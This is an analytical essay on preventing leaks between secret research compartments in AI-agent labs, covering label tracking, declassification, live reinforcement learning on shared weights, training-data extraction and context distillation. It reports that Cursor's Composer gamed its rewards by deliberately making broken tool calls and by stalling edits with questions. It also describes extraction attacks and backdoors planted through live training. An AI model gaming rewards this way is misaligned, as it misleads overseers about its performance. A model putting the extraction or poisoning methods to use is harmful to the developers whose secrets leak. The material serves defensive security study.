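Operating systems limit how data mixes by giving each program its own area of memory. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, looked for comparable protection in four widely used open-source agents. All four put trusted and untrusted data into one context. Nothing separates the data within a context, so any word the model writes may depend on any word already there.

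### Labels that follow the information

Since nobody can tell which parts of a context influenced a sentence, the safe assumption is that all of them did. A derived text therefore takes the union of its sources' labels:

L(output) = L(source 1) ∪ L(source 2) ∪ …

An agent may read a labelled text only if it has clearance for every compartment on the label. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) states the same rule in terms of readers. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text derived from both. Because labels accumulate as texts are combined, the set of permitted readers can shrink but not grow.

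The rule soon leaves the four-part recipe with no readers. Suppose most agents have clearance for one compartment each. A scheduling agent has clearance for data and optimizer, because it has to fit the learning rate to the order of the text. A pre-training agent has clearance for those two and architecture, but no agent has clearance for all four.

| Note | Label | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
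| Mathematics text helps most near the end | Data | Data agents, the scheduling agent, the pre-training agent |
| The same lesson, with the learning rate it needs | Data, optimizer | The scheduling agent, the pre-training agent |
| The same lesson, with the architecture that tolerates that rate | Data, optimizer, architecture | The pre-training agent |
| A consolidated lesson that also says which reward design suits the resulting model | All four | Nobody |

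The last note is probably the most useful one in the laboratory. It also summarizes the whole recipe fairly well, so the rule worked exactly as the developer specified.

The rule also blocks harmless text. The agent's context has a label too, which adds the labels of everything the agent reads and is applied to everything it writes. If the pre-training agent reads the three-label note in the morning and discovers a failing disk in the afternoon, its warning about the disk carries all three labels. The warning doesn't depend on the recipe, but no program can verify that. Starting a fresh session for each task helps, because an empty context has an empty label.

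Permissions and labels can restore much of the guarantee that shared memory removed. If every note has the right label and the system checks every route between agents, an agent's context contains only material from compartments it is allowed to read. Changing the contents of the other compartments would not change that context.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) work out which properties label tracking can enforce. For secrecy, it can enforce explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy covers information that a system copies or computes into its output, but not what an observer can infer from the system's choice of actions. For example, if an agent starts a training job only when a secret experiment has succeeded, anyone who sees the job appear learns that it succeeded, even if the job's files all have correct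 labels.

### Remembering what an agent has read

The scheduling agent has its clearances from the start. Under the Chinese Wall rule, which David Brewer and Michael Nash proposed in 1989 for firms whose staff advise competing clients, a person's access depends on what they have already read. An analyst may begin with any bank's files, but after reading them may not open a rival bank's.

A second rule covers writing. Suppose one analyst works for Bank A and an oil company, and a colleague works for Bank B and the same oil company. If the first analyst copied Bank A's figures into the oil company's files, the colleague could read them. Brewer and Nash therefore bar an analyst who has read one client's confidential files from writing to another's. They exempt information sanitized so that it no longer identifies the client.

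A developer could treat the four parts of the recipe as rival clients. A fresh instance could then take any task, but once it opened a file from one compartment, it would lose access to the other three for the rest of the session. Labels would never build up, because no context would hold more than one part. But this would rule out the scheduling agent, and nobody would fit the learning rate to the data.

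RAND's level 5 rule for staff is similar, but it lets people change compartments after a cooling-off period. An AI instance with no memory could change compartments immediately. If the instance keeps a memory store, the record of what it has read must stay with the store. Otherwise, starting a new session would erase the record but not the knowledge.

### Declassification, and the new weak point

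The final training run uses all four parts, so they have to be combined at some point. For level 3 of the RAND framework, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose that build systems assemble sensitive components only when a job runs, then remove or lock the assembled version. This way, no agent has to read the full recipe. However, the results depend on all four parts and so carry all four labels, which means that under the strict rule nobody is allowed to find out whether the training succeeded.

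Declassification is an approved exception in which someone releases information with fewer labels than its sources had. It is easiest to control when the released information has a fixed form. Costa and colleagues attach data types to labels so that a policy can allow a yes-or-no answer and forbid free text. One such answer reveals at most one bit, and n answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities. Twenty answers can distinguish about a million, enough to specify a learning rate to several digits. The developer therefore has to limit the number of releases as well as judge each one.

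Free text needs a reviewer before it can be released. To release a summary of the four-label note, the reviewer would have to read all four parts, which would make that person the most useful one in the company for an attacker to target. Declassifying before consolidating is safer. Each compartment releases its own summaries to a common store, and consolidation runs only on those. No reviewer then needs to know more than one part, but the data reviewer may still approve a summary that becomes revealing when read alongside one from the optimizer compartment.

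Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue for a similar default. In their example, an agent learns one user's crystallography methods, saves them in a shared playbook, and later reveals that user's unpublished work to a colleague. Under their proposal, software outside the model would refuse any write to memory shared across users unless someone had explicitly declassified the content, and it would log each release. They set a target for future systems of fewer than 5% wrongful refusals on representative tasks, but report no measurements.

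Reviewers may not keep up with the summaries they have to approve. Kim and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve about 93% of permission requests, and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Those requests concern commands rather than secrets, but a reviewer with hundreds of technical summaries to approve would probably also approve most of them and grow less attentive. An insider who wanted to move a secret could then submit a dull-looking summary, and would have little reason to break into a compartment.

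RAND's level 3 alarms would also work poorly, because consolidation across compartments looks just like the repeated copying that should set them off. If the developer exempts consolidation, the alarms won't go off when consolidation combines the four parts.

### Tagging files, and tracking what the model has read

RAND's framework puts the labels in the operating system. At level 3, each sensitive file has a tag with its compartment and handling rules, and the system uses the tag to block forbidden copies or uploads. At level 4, the kernel, the core program that controls access to files and hardware, also tags anything derived from a tagged file, such as exports and intermediate results. When Dr Chen writes a document that draws on the ALPINE summary, it inherits the summary's restrictions.

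This works well for copying, but it is harder to apply to a language model. An operating system can track which process opened which file, but if one server runs the model for all four compartments, a single process receives prompts from each of them. If the kernel treats that process as one reader, every reply carries all four tags. If it exempts the server, text loses its tags when it passes through the model. The software that runs the agent therefore has to maintain a separate label for each instance's context.

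Flowsh, which Kim and colleagues built at Microsoft, tracks labels for agents that run commands on a computer. Each command starts with the label of the agent's context. As it runs, a monitor adds labels for the files it reads, and a proxy adds labels for its network traffic. The system checks each network request before sending it and each file change before applying it. The command's output returns to the agent's context with the accumulated label. Any file the command changes keeps its label on disk, so an agent that opens the file weeks later inherits the restrictions.

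Fides, an earlier Microsoft system described by Costa and colleagues, is designed to keep the context's label from growing. When a tool returns sensitive data, Fides can put the data in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. An agent could then pass the optimizer settings to a training job without reading them. If the agent needs a fact from the variable, a second model with no tools reads the contents and replies in a fixed format.

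Both systems make the final decision in ordinary code, and the measured costs are moderate:

| System | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fides, with GPT-4o | Basic agent, policies enforced | 8% more tasks completed |
| Fides, with OpenAI's o1 | Basic agent, policies enforced | 16% more tasks completed |
| Fides | Basic agent, policy checks switched off | 6.3% lower task performance |
| Flowsh, on 17 office-style tasks | Permissive sandbox that asks for approval | 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks completed, 5.8 times fewer approval requests per task |
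| Flowsh, on Terminal-Bench | Permissive sandbox that asks for approval | 9.7 percentage points fewer tasks completed, 22.5 times fewer approval requests per task |

The gains for Fides arise because a basic agent's context quickly picks up labels that block its later actions, while Fides keeps some of those labels out. The 6.3% penalty comes from the extra machinery alone, before any policy blocks anything.

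These drawbacks would probably be greater in a partitioned laboratory. Both projects focus on an agent that does a user's ordinary work while an attacker tries to hijack it, and much of that work can be done without any forbidden flow of information. Research on the recipe would need such flows much more often, because the recipe's parts depend on each other.

A developer would also have to choose a stricter policy than some users need. Kim and colleagues describe a looser policy that lets data go to unauthorised readers as long as no untrusted content influenced the decision to send it. This suits a person who wants an agent to send a confidential file to a new client. It would not stop the data agent from sharing a true and useful lesson with the optimizer compartment, because nobody has manipulated that agent.

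### Secret memory and corrupted memory

Labels on shared memory can provide two kinds of protection that are easy to confuse. Secrecy labels record who may read a piece of information, while integrity labels record whether to trust it. Much of the work on securing agent memory concerns integrity, because a planted instruction can stay in a memory store and take effect in a later session.

Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, give unusually strong guarantees of this kind. Their system trusts only what the user typed or confirmed, and hides everything else from the main model until someone approves the exact text at a gate. They prove that if two runs differ only in their untrusted content, and the gate's displays and decisions are the same in both, the agent behaves the same way. The proof assistant Lean has checked the core of the argument. The theorem closely resembles noninterference,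 but it protects the agent from the influence of outside content, whereas a partitioned laboratory needs to contain accurate content that belongs to the developer.

An integrity check would therefore accept the recipe, because it should accept a sound result from a careful data agent. PerMIT's shared memory would even spread the result faster. Once enough users have endorsed an entry, others can use it without confirming it again, and an algorithmic insight would collect endorsements quickly because it works. In the team's tests, up to 90 agents built a shared knowledge base through such endorsements. None of the directly planted attacks reached the endorsed tier, and new agents did better on telecom support tasks.

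Secrecy labels, by contrast, limit where information can go but don't stop agents from relying on false information. They would keep a false note about the learning rate inside the optimizer compartment, but every optimizer agent could still read it and act on it. A developer who worries about both leaks and false notes needs both secrecy and integrity labels, which Fides and Flowsh track together.

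### The label on an updated model

So far the weights have had no label, because they came from training that ended before the recipe existed. If the developer updates them on agents' work, they become derived data like any note:

L(θ + Δ) = L(θ) ∪ L(trajectories used for the update)

Everything the model writes depends on its weights, so every output carries the weights' label. If the first update uses trajectories from only the data compartment, anything the model then writes for an optimizer agent carries both the data and optimizer labels, so that agent may not read the model's replies. After updates from all four compartments, every output, even a spelling correction, carries all four labels, and no agent may read it.

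A fresh session no longer helps, because it clears the context but not the weights. The Chinese Wall rule gives the same result, because the model's reading history now includes its training, so every instance has already read all four clients' files before it starts work.

To keep using the model, the developer could approve each update as a declassification. But nobody can read billions of small weight changes and judge what they reveal, as a person could with a one-page summary. The developer could instead keep separate weights for each compartment, for example as adapters, and give up the shared learning. The label doesn't help the developer choose, because it is the same whether the update taught the model the entire data mixture or almost nothing.

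## What updating shared weights from live work carries across

How much of a secret an update carries into shared weights depends on the training method, how much other data the update includes, and how often the secret appears in the update. Some companies already train on live work at scale.

### A new version every five hours

Composer is the coding model in Cursor, an editor with built-in AI agents. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor updates the model with reinforcement learning, which makes its better-scored actions more likely. One cycle takes about five hours.

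1. Cursor serves the current version to its users.
2. It collects billions of tokens from their interactions and turns their responses into rewards, numbers that score what the model did.
3. It calculates from the rewards how to adjust all the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If the tests show no significant loss of ability, it deploys the new version and starts again.

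Cursor trains on real users because developers can convincingly simulate a programmer's computer but not the person using it. When Cursor compared versions, the updated model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

The tests in step 4 check for lost ability, so a version that had memorised a customer's training script would pass them. Composer has already learned things that nobody meant to teach it. Cursor used to discard examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by deliberately making broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Cursor's monitoring caught that habit, which would otherwise have sharply reduced the rate of edits, but that kind of monitoring wouldn't reveal a memorised secret.

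*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system for the same purpose. An agent connects to it through an ordinary chat interface. The system stores each finished job in a buffer, trains on samples from the buffer while the agent keeps working, and loads the result into the running server. It trains only an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model, but every instance on the server uses the same adapter.

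| | Composer | CLaaS |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that change | All | One shared adapter |
| Data in each update | Drawn from billions of tokens | 32 stored examples |
| Time | About five hours per cycle | 5 to 10 seconds per training step |
| Reuse of old data | Little or none | For up to 50 updates |

Fallah and colleagues tested CLaaS on 100 scenarios in which an attacker tried to talk a small model, Qwen3-8B, into breaking its instructions. The untrained model resisted 27% of the time. Putting feedback from earlier scenarios into its context didn't help (24%), but the best method of updating its weights raised resistance to 75%. The test covered only one task and one small model, but a developer who saw a similar gap in their own tests would have a strong reason to start training on live work.

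Few developers seem to update shared weights from live work yet. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* described deployed models as frozen between separate rounds of training, and said that continual learning had not reached frontier models at scale. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* says the industry has settled on external memory instead, such as user profiles and instruction files that agents reload each session. Fallah and colleagues wrote in June that adaptation still relied mainly on context. There seems to be no public count of developers who update shared weights this way, and a laboratory could do it internally without announcing it. Still, information probably passes between agents more often through memory files than through shared weights today.

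### Where the context enters an update

As before, θ is the weights and x is the agent's context. The agent writes tokens y₁, y₂, …, and the model gives each token yₜ a probability p(yₜ | θ, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁).

Supervised training makes a recorded output more likely. The change to the weights is

Δ = η Σₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | θ, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Here ∇, the gradient, is the direction to move the weights that raises the quantity after it fastest, and η sets the step size. If an optimizer agent writes a settings file, the settings are among the yₜ, and training makes the model more likely to write them again. The files the agent read are in x, and they affect the direction of the step. Some developers also train on the whole transcript, which trains the model to reproduce the contents of x too.

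Policy-gradient reinforcement learning multiplies the same sum by one number:

Δ = η A Σₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | θ, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

A is the advantage, which measures how much better the job went than expected. A positive advantage makes the model more likely to act the same way in the same context, and a negative one makes it less likely. The version in CLaaS corrects for old data and limits the size of each change, but its probabilities still depend on everything the agent had read by that turn.

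The calculation inside one layer of the network shows how x affects the weights. A layer multiplies a list of numbers h by a matrix of weights W. For each token, the gradient for W is

δhᵀ

where δ is a list of numbers for how the layer's output should change. The network computes h from the text in the context. If two agents write the same word after reading different files, h will normally differ, and so will the change to W. The advantage only stretches, shrinks or reverses that change.

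### Why a small reward can accompany a large leak

Reinforcement learning can seem to leak very little, because each reward carries so little information. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how Cursor trains its autocomplete model, Tab. In its simplified example, the reward is 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if Tab suggests nothing. A signal with three possible values carries at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. A page of text contains thousands of bits, so a model that learned only a bit or two from each job would need thousands of jobs to learn a page.

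Even if this were right, the volume of live work would weaken it. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, which at 1.6 bits each could carry at most about 630 million bits, or 80 megabytes.

The larger mistake is to count only the information in the reward. Let R be the reward, s the secret, and I(a ; b) the information that a gives about b, in bits. The argument correctly shows that

I(Δ ; R | x, y) ≤ log₂ 3

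This limits how much the update Δ reveals about the reward R to someone who already has the agent's context x and output y. Leakage is the information that Δ carries about the secret s, written I(Δ ; s). The same limit doesn't apply to leakage, because the developer computes Δ from x, y and R together, and x may contain the whole secret.

Suppose every job earns a reward of 1 and the developer sets A equal to the reward. The reward then carries no information, but the update still depends on everything the agent read and wrote, because with A = 1 the policy-gradient rule is identical to the supervised rule applied to the agent's own output.

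The original argument is partly defensible, because the pushes towards an agent's various outputs would cancel on average if it could repeat the same job many times with a constant reward. A live job usually happens only once, so some of the push remains as noise, and noise that depends on a secret can still reveal something about it. Averaging mainly preserves the behaviour that earned higher rewards. That is the worst behaviour to preserve in the four-part recipe, because an optimizer agent gets better results when it uses the secret learning rate, so the rewards consistently train the shared model to write that learning rate.

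Newer methods also give the model much more than a single number. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes adding a short written hint at the point where the model made a mistake, then training the model without the hint to match the probabilities it gives with the hint. This supplies a target for every token in that turn. Cursor doesn't say that it uses hints in the live loop, but the best-performing method in CLaaS learns in a similar way from written feedback. If the feedback on a failed job were "keep the learning rate below 0.0003", training would push the model in every compartment to act as though it had read that sentence.

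### How little room a recipe needs

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights) to measure how much information a model can store. They measured capacity using random data, which has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. GPT-type models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter.

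Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits, based on this result and an earlier one for invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds about 0.8 bits for a family of small models trained on random labels.

Suppose a written version of the recipe takes 2,000 characters, about a page, at 8 bits each, or 16,000 bits in total. Storing the recipe would take 20,000 parameters at 0.8 bits per parameter, or about 4,400 at 3.6 bits. Composer 2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, so even the larger figure is about one parameter in 50 million.

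The estimate assumes that capacities measured in small models trained from scratch also apply to updates of a very large model that already stores a lot of other knowledge. It probably overstates the size of the recipe, because a model already trained on English and machine learning has to store only what it couldn't have predicted. The riskiest assumption is that training repeats the text often enough for the model to store it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising every fact in the database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The model therefore has plenty of room for the recipe, but live training may not store it.

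### Getting training data back out

Researchers have been extracting training data from language models for years. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) showed that this was possible even with ChatGPT, whose training as a helpful assistant had seemed to prevent it.

More recent work looks at post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model particular skills. This is closer to how a model would learn from agents' work. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, a model whose developers published its training data. They gave it only the markers that open a user's turn, let it continue, and repeated this a million times. They then compared its outputs with the 939,000 examples from one stage of post-training.

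Few outputs matched an example almost word for word, but the team found at least ten times as many matches when they compared meanings. In one case the model reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question with the same working and correct answer, and changed only the wrong options. A filter that looks for copied strings would miss the new version, though a competitor could use it just as well as the original.

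To test how useful the extracted data was, Barbero and colleagues trained a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 extracted examples and compared it with one trained on the real data. The two models scored similarly on most of the eight benchmarks, but the one trained on extracted data was much worse at following instructions (50% against 66%). This is worrying for a developer that keeps its data mixture secret, because a thief could recover much of the mixture's benefit without an exact copy.

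They found the same problem after reinforcement learning. The model Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained on mathematics questions, with rewards for its answers. The questions served only as context, yet the model wrote some of them out word for word. The probability of some questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ before training to 10⁻⁵ after it, a factor of a million.

A factor of a million is about 20 bits of information, while a right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit per attempt. The comparison isn't exact, because the model may have attempted each question many times, and part of the rise may come from learning what such questions generally look like. Barbero and colleagues don't know what causes the rise, but it is evidence that text can pass from the context into the weights even when the model isn't trained to reproduce it.

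These experiments can't show whether supervised training leaks more than reinforcement learning, because the team tested the two methods on different models. There is some reason to expect that it does, since Fallah and colleagues cite research in which reinforcement learning changed fewer weights and disturbed existing knowledge less. But even one weight in a million is about a million weights in a model of Composer 2.5's size, far more than the recipe needs.

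Unplanned training runs also carry this risk. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes experiments in which several services shared a model that absorbed sensitive information during retraining and later reproduced it without access to the source.

### Every instance becomes a place to ask

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list coding assistants as one way that insights leak. If a company trains an assistant on its whole codebase, the assistant can suggest code from repositories that the user isn't allowed to open.

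Such a leak can happen without bad intent. An engineer in the optimizer compartment might write the first few lines of a script that loads training data and let the assistant finish it. If the assistant fills in the real proportions of each kind of text, the engineer now has part of the data recipe and may not realise the numbers are real.

At level 4 of the RAND framework, developers who work on sensitive insights may not use assistants that send data to an outside vendor. That rule keeps their code from the vendor, but an assistant hosted inside the company can still carry code between compartments. A strict reading of level 4's limit on shared resources would rule out a common model that learns from every compartment.

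Someone who deliberately looks for the secret has a harder task than the engineer who finds it by accident, because a model asked for the data mixture may give a made-up one. But an insider with access to both an old and a new version can ask each one many times. If the old version's answers vary widely and the new version keeps giving the same proportions, those proportions may well have come from live work.

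Not everyone can use Barbero and colleagues' method, because it requires control over the markers around the user's text, which chat services normally add themselves. Someone who steals the weights has complete control over these markers, and an agent with direct access to the company's model server might too.

### When customers share a model that learns

Companies that rent the same model from one provider could face this problem too. At present, a customer can assess the risk one context at a time. An agent is dangerous if its context combines secret information, text from untrusted sources, and a way to send data out. Any two of these are usually acceptable, because an attacker then can't plant an instruction, has nothing to steal, or can't get the data out.

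If the shared weights learn from every customer, checking each context is no longer enough. A secret could enter the model during one customer's session and come out during a competitor's, even though neither session contained all three ingredients. The customer would have to keep its secrets from the model or trust the provider to stop competitors from extracting them. Untrusted text causes a similar problem, because a planted instruction might reach the customer through the weights without appearing in a file.

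This argument assumes that the model learns a great deal from a few examples and that a determined user can get around its safeguards. Current evidence supports the second assumption better than the first. CLaaS learned quickly from 100 scenarios, but it learned a general habit of resisting attacks, which is easier to learn than one company's confidential figures.

Giving each customer separate weights would solve the problem but cost more. Providers save money by processing many customers' requests together, which they can do because the requests all use the same weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* predicts that using different weights for different users would undo that saving, although adapters may preserve much of it.

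An attacker could also use live training to plant hidden behavior in the model. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, security staff at leading AI companies worry about poisoned training data that would make a model behave normally until it met a certain phrase or date, and then copy insights to a less secure place. Live training might let an attacker do this from an ordinary user account, instead of having to get a file into the dataset as ordinary training requires. A five-hour cycle also leaves little time to inspect what users contributed.

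### More copies to guard

When a developer updates a model's weights from secret work, the new weights hold another copy of some of that work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that extra copies of data often get weaker protection than the original, and they list saved versions of a model in training among the places where insights end up. Updating every five hours produces about 1,750 versions a year. If the developer keeps them all, for example to trace when a fault appeared, each one needs protection, including any on a forgotten backup server.

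Two successive versions of the model can reveal more together than either alone, because the difference between them, Δ, contains only what the model learned in between. A thief with several guesses about the secret learning rate could check which guess became more probable from one version to the next, much as Barbero and colleagues compared a model before and after training.

The training system may be an even better target. To compute an update for all four compartments, it has to gather their trajectories in one place. The buffer in CLaaS holds up to 512 examples in their original wording. A thief who reached a buffer like that in a research laboratory could read the recipe directly instead of extracting it from the weights. The training system therefore needs at least as much protection as the most secret compartment that feeds it.

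Nor can the developer reliably edit a secret out of the weights after a mistake, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out.

### How rare is the secret?

There is a good case that live training leaves little for anyone to extract. Suppose an update averages over N jobs of similar length, and only one of them contains the secret. Let g be that job's gradient, and take A = 1. For a small step, the job's own contribution to the log-probability of its output is about

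(η / N) |g|²

When an update draws on more jobs, each job leaves a fainter trace. A 500-token secret in an update built from two billion tokens makes up one part in four million. Jackson and colleagues say of Composer that the signal from live use is noisy and that the model needs large batches to improve at all. If it takes that many interactions for training to pick up useful behaviour, the model probably won't retain a paragraph that appeared once.

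Small systems give secrets much less protection. Each CLaaS update uses 32 examples, so a single example containing a secret could make up about 3% of the update. If an example stays in a full buffer for 50 updates, the system will use it about three times on average.

The most important factor is how often the secret recurs. If it appears in k of the N jobs and pushes the weights in roughly the same direction each time, its contribution grows in proportion to k/N. A Cursor customer's private algorithm might appear in a few jobs out of millions. But in a laboratory with four compartments, the agents work on the recipe all day. If a quarter of the jobs come from the optimizer compartment and most of their settings files contain the same learning rate, k/N is close to a quarter, and a larger batch doesn't reduce it. Barbero and colleagues also found that models seemed more likely to reproduce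 examples that had many similar versions in the training data.

Morris and colleagues report that once a model's capacity is full, it memorises less of each example and starts to learn general patterns. This may help the developer less than it seems to, because their measure of memorisation deliberately excludes those patterns. An algorithmic insight is often a general pattern, such as a rule for when to lower the learning rate that works in hundreds of experiments. A model could learn the rule thoroughly and still score low on memorisation.

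The large-batch argument is convincing for one customer's secret in a product with millions of users, but weak for a laboratory that trains a model on its own research. Even there, a new idea that one agent has written down once is probably hard to recover, though it becomes easier as other agents adopt it.

Before trusting the model with real secrets, a developer could roughly estimate how often a value has to appear in one compartment's work before it crosses into another. RAND's level 4 already calls for planting variants of sensitive insights so that the company can recognise a leak outside. The developer could plant several false settings in one compartment's work, each at a different frequency, and question the model from another compartment after every update. If the model revealed none of them, that would show only that those questions had failed, and someone with a stolen copy of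 the weights could keep trying others.

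## What passes to later models trained on agents' records

A developer could respond to the risks of live training by keeping the weights frozen and later training a successor on the agents' pooled trajectories. Suppose the agents in the four compartments run on frozen weights for six months, with no shared memory. Noninterference holds in every session during that time, but it fails as soon as an agent runs on the new weights, because they were trained on trajectories from all four compartments.

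The delay makes this failure easy to miss. No violation took place during those six months, so the access logs show none. The security staff who set up the compartments may not know what the training team does with old logs. A trajectory also remains a risk as long as the developer keeps it, because any later training run might include it.

### Why developers want the records

A model learns little about how to do research from published papers, because they mostly report the final result and leave out the decisions that led to it. In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) found such decisions in commit histories, the saved sequences of changes to a project's code. Training on them helped models with new research decisions.

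Records like these are scarce. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) describes a system that generates artificial research tasks and trajectories, because existing methods could not supply enough varied data on the process of machine-learning research. *IdeaTrail* (2026) contains only 1,170 research trajectories, because long ones are expensive to produce and check. A laboratory whose agents do research all day gets such records as a by-product, including the results of real research.

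*Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system for mathematics research, proposes training the underlying model on runs whose results passed an outside check. In *DiscoveryRSI*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) have already trained a model on the records of agents that develop life-science hypotheses. After two rounds of improvement, the hypotheses' average quality score rose from 4.86 to 5.39. The team also changed the agents' workflow, so training may not account for the whole gain.

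### What each stage of the pipeline keeps

A cautious developer might put the records through five stages: logging, selecting successes, redacting, rewriting and training. Logging stores all four parts of the recipe in full. This adds little risk while the logs stay in their own compartments, but pooling them puts the whole recipe in one place for the first time.

Selecting successful runs for training concentrates the secret in the training data. An optimizer agent that tried forty learning rates may have only two successful runs, and those contain the learning rate worth stealing. Zhong and colleagues also select within each run, crediting the steps that contributed to a good hypothesis and training the model to reproduce only those. Failed actions and tool output stay in the record as context, where they can still affect the update.

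*Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) argues that training data should keep abandoned branches and failed replications because successes alone are insufficient. For the recipe, the training set would then include a list of dead ends that would also be useful to a competitor.

Redaction then removes names and figures, and rewriting turns long records into short lessons. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a model extract lessons from its own games before training, and found the lessons much more effective than the raw trajectories. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) also condense long records first, to concentrate the information that matters for the task. Rewriting therefore resembles the dreaming process for shared memory, in that its purpose is to keep the useful part.

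The table follows the four-part recipe through these stages, with invented contents.

| Part | Selected logs | After redaction | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data mixture | Exact proportions and the best order | The order | "Save the most valuable text for the end." |
| Optimizer settings | The learning rate and when to lower it | The shape of the schedule | "Keep the rate high until late in training." |
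| Architecture change | Working code | The same code with new names | A description of the change and when it helps |
| Reward design | Scoring rules and their weights | The rules | "Score the intermediate steps as well as the answer." |

Redaction protects the optimizer settings most, because their exact figures matter, and the architecture change least, because the idea is in the structure of the code. Some version of each of the four parts reaches the last stage.

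### Training a model to act as if it had read the file

The developer could finish with ordinary supervised training on the records, but context distillation passes on much more of their effect. It trains a student model, which doesn't have a given document in its context, to imitate a teacher model that does. Both usually start from the same weights. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) traces the method to 2021, when researchers used it to build a fixed set of principles into a model.

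Let c be the document, x the task, θ₀ the original weights and θ the weights in training. The student's loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

L(θ) = D( p(· | θ₀, x, c) ‖ p(· | θ, x) )

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions over outputs:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) log₂ [p(y) / q(y)]

It is zero when the teacher and student give every possible output the same probability, and positive otherwise.

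Suppose c is the secret settings file, x is a request for a training script, and the next token is the learning rate. The teacher has read the file and gives the right value a probability of 0.9, while the student gives it 0.02. If we group all other values together, the divergence at that token is

0.9 log₂(0.9 / 0.02) + 0.1 log₂(0.1 / 0.98) ≈ 4.6 bits

Where both models predict a closing bracket, the divergence is close to zero. Training therefore has the most effect on the tokens where the secret changes the prediction.

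This is the opposite of noninterference. If the loss reaches zero, the student behaves exactly like an agent that has the file open. Training with a different file c′ would have produced a student that behaves as though it had read c′. This training is meant to reproduce the file's effect, whereas leakage was a side effect of the reinforcement learning in the previous section.

In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) have the student write its own answer without the document, and use the teacher's probabilities to correct it token by token. This way, the student practises on the kind of text it will produce later. When the same model is both teacher and student, researchers call this self-distillation.

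The method's design allows it to carry lessons across compartments when it is applied to agents' records. Dong and colleagues collect lessons from one set of trajectories and pair them at random with half-finished jobs from another set. If the pool covers all four compartments, the teacher's document for a data agent's job may be a lesson about the learning rate from the optimizer compartment. The student then learns to do the job as if it had read that lesson.

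### How much reaches the weights

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training on new facts, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's original training data ended. Gou and colleagues trained a model on agents' own records of attempting each of 749 software tasks several times, then tested it on the same tasks without the records. Ye and colleagues had models write notes on puzzle games and distilled the notes. The table gives results as percentages, except for the text adventures, where it gives a normalised score.

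| Material | Without it | In the context | Distilled into the weights | Ordinary training on the raw material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (Shenfeld and colleagues) | 0 | 91 | 89 | 9 |
| Records of 749 software tasks (Gou and colleagues) | 5.3 | 76.4 | 51.4 | 8.0 |
| Records of six text adventures (Gou and colleagues) | 18.5 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 17.8 |
| Notes on the puzzle game Sokoban (Ye and colleagues) | 9.4 | 48.4 | 53.9 | Not tested |

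On the software tasks, distillation kept 64.8% of the improvement from having the records in context, while ordinary training kept 3.8%. In Sokoban, the distilled model did better than a model with the notes in context.

The news experiment also included indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025. The distilled model answered 98% of them correctly, compared with 80% for a model fine-tuned on questions and answers about the articles. Some distilled models began their answers with phrases like "Based on the text", although they had no text to consult.

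These experiments probably overstate how much of the recipe a successor would retain, because each devoted a whole training run to a small body of material, whereas a successor would learn from many other records too. However, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning grew with model size, from four points at 7 billion parameters to seven at 14 billion.

The poor results of ordinary training are only mildly reassuring. They suggest that training directly on raw logs passes on little ability, but a test of ability doesn't measure how much text a thief could extract. The poor results also give developers a reason to switch to distillation.

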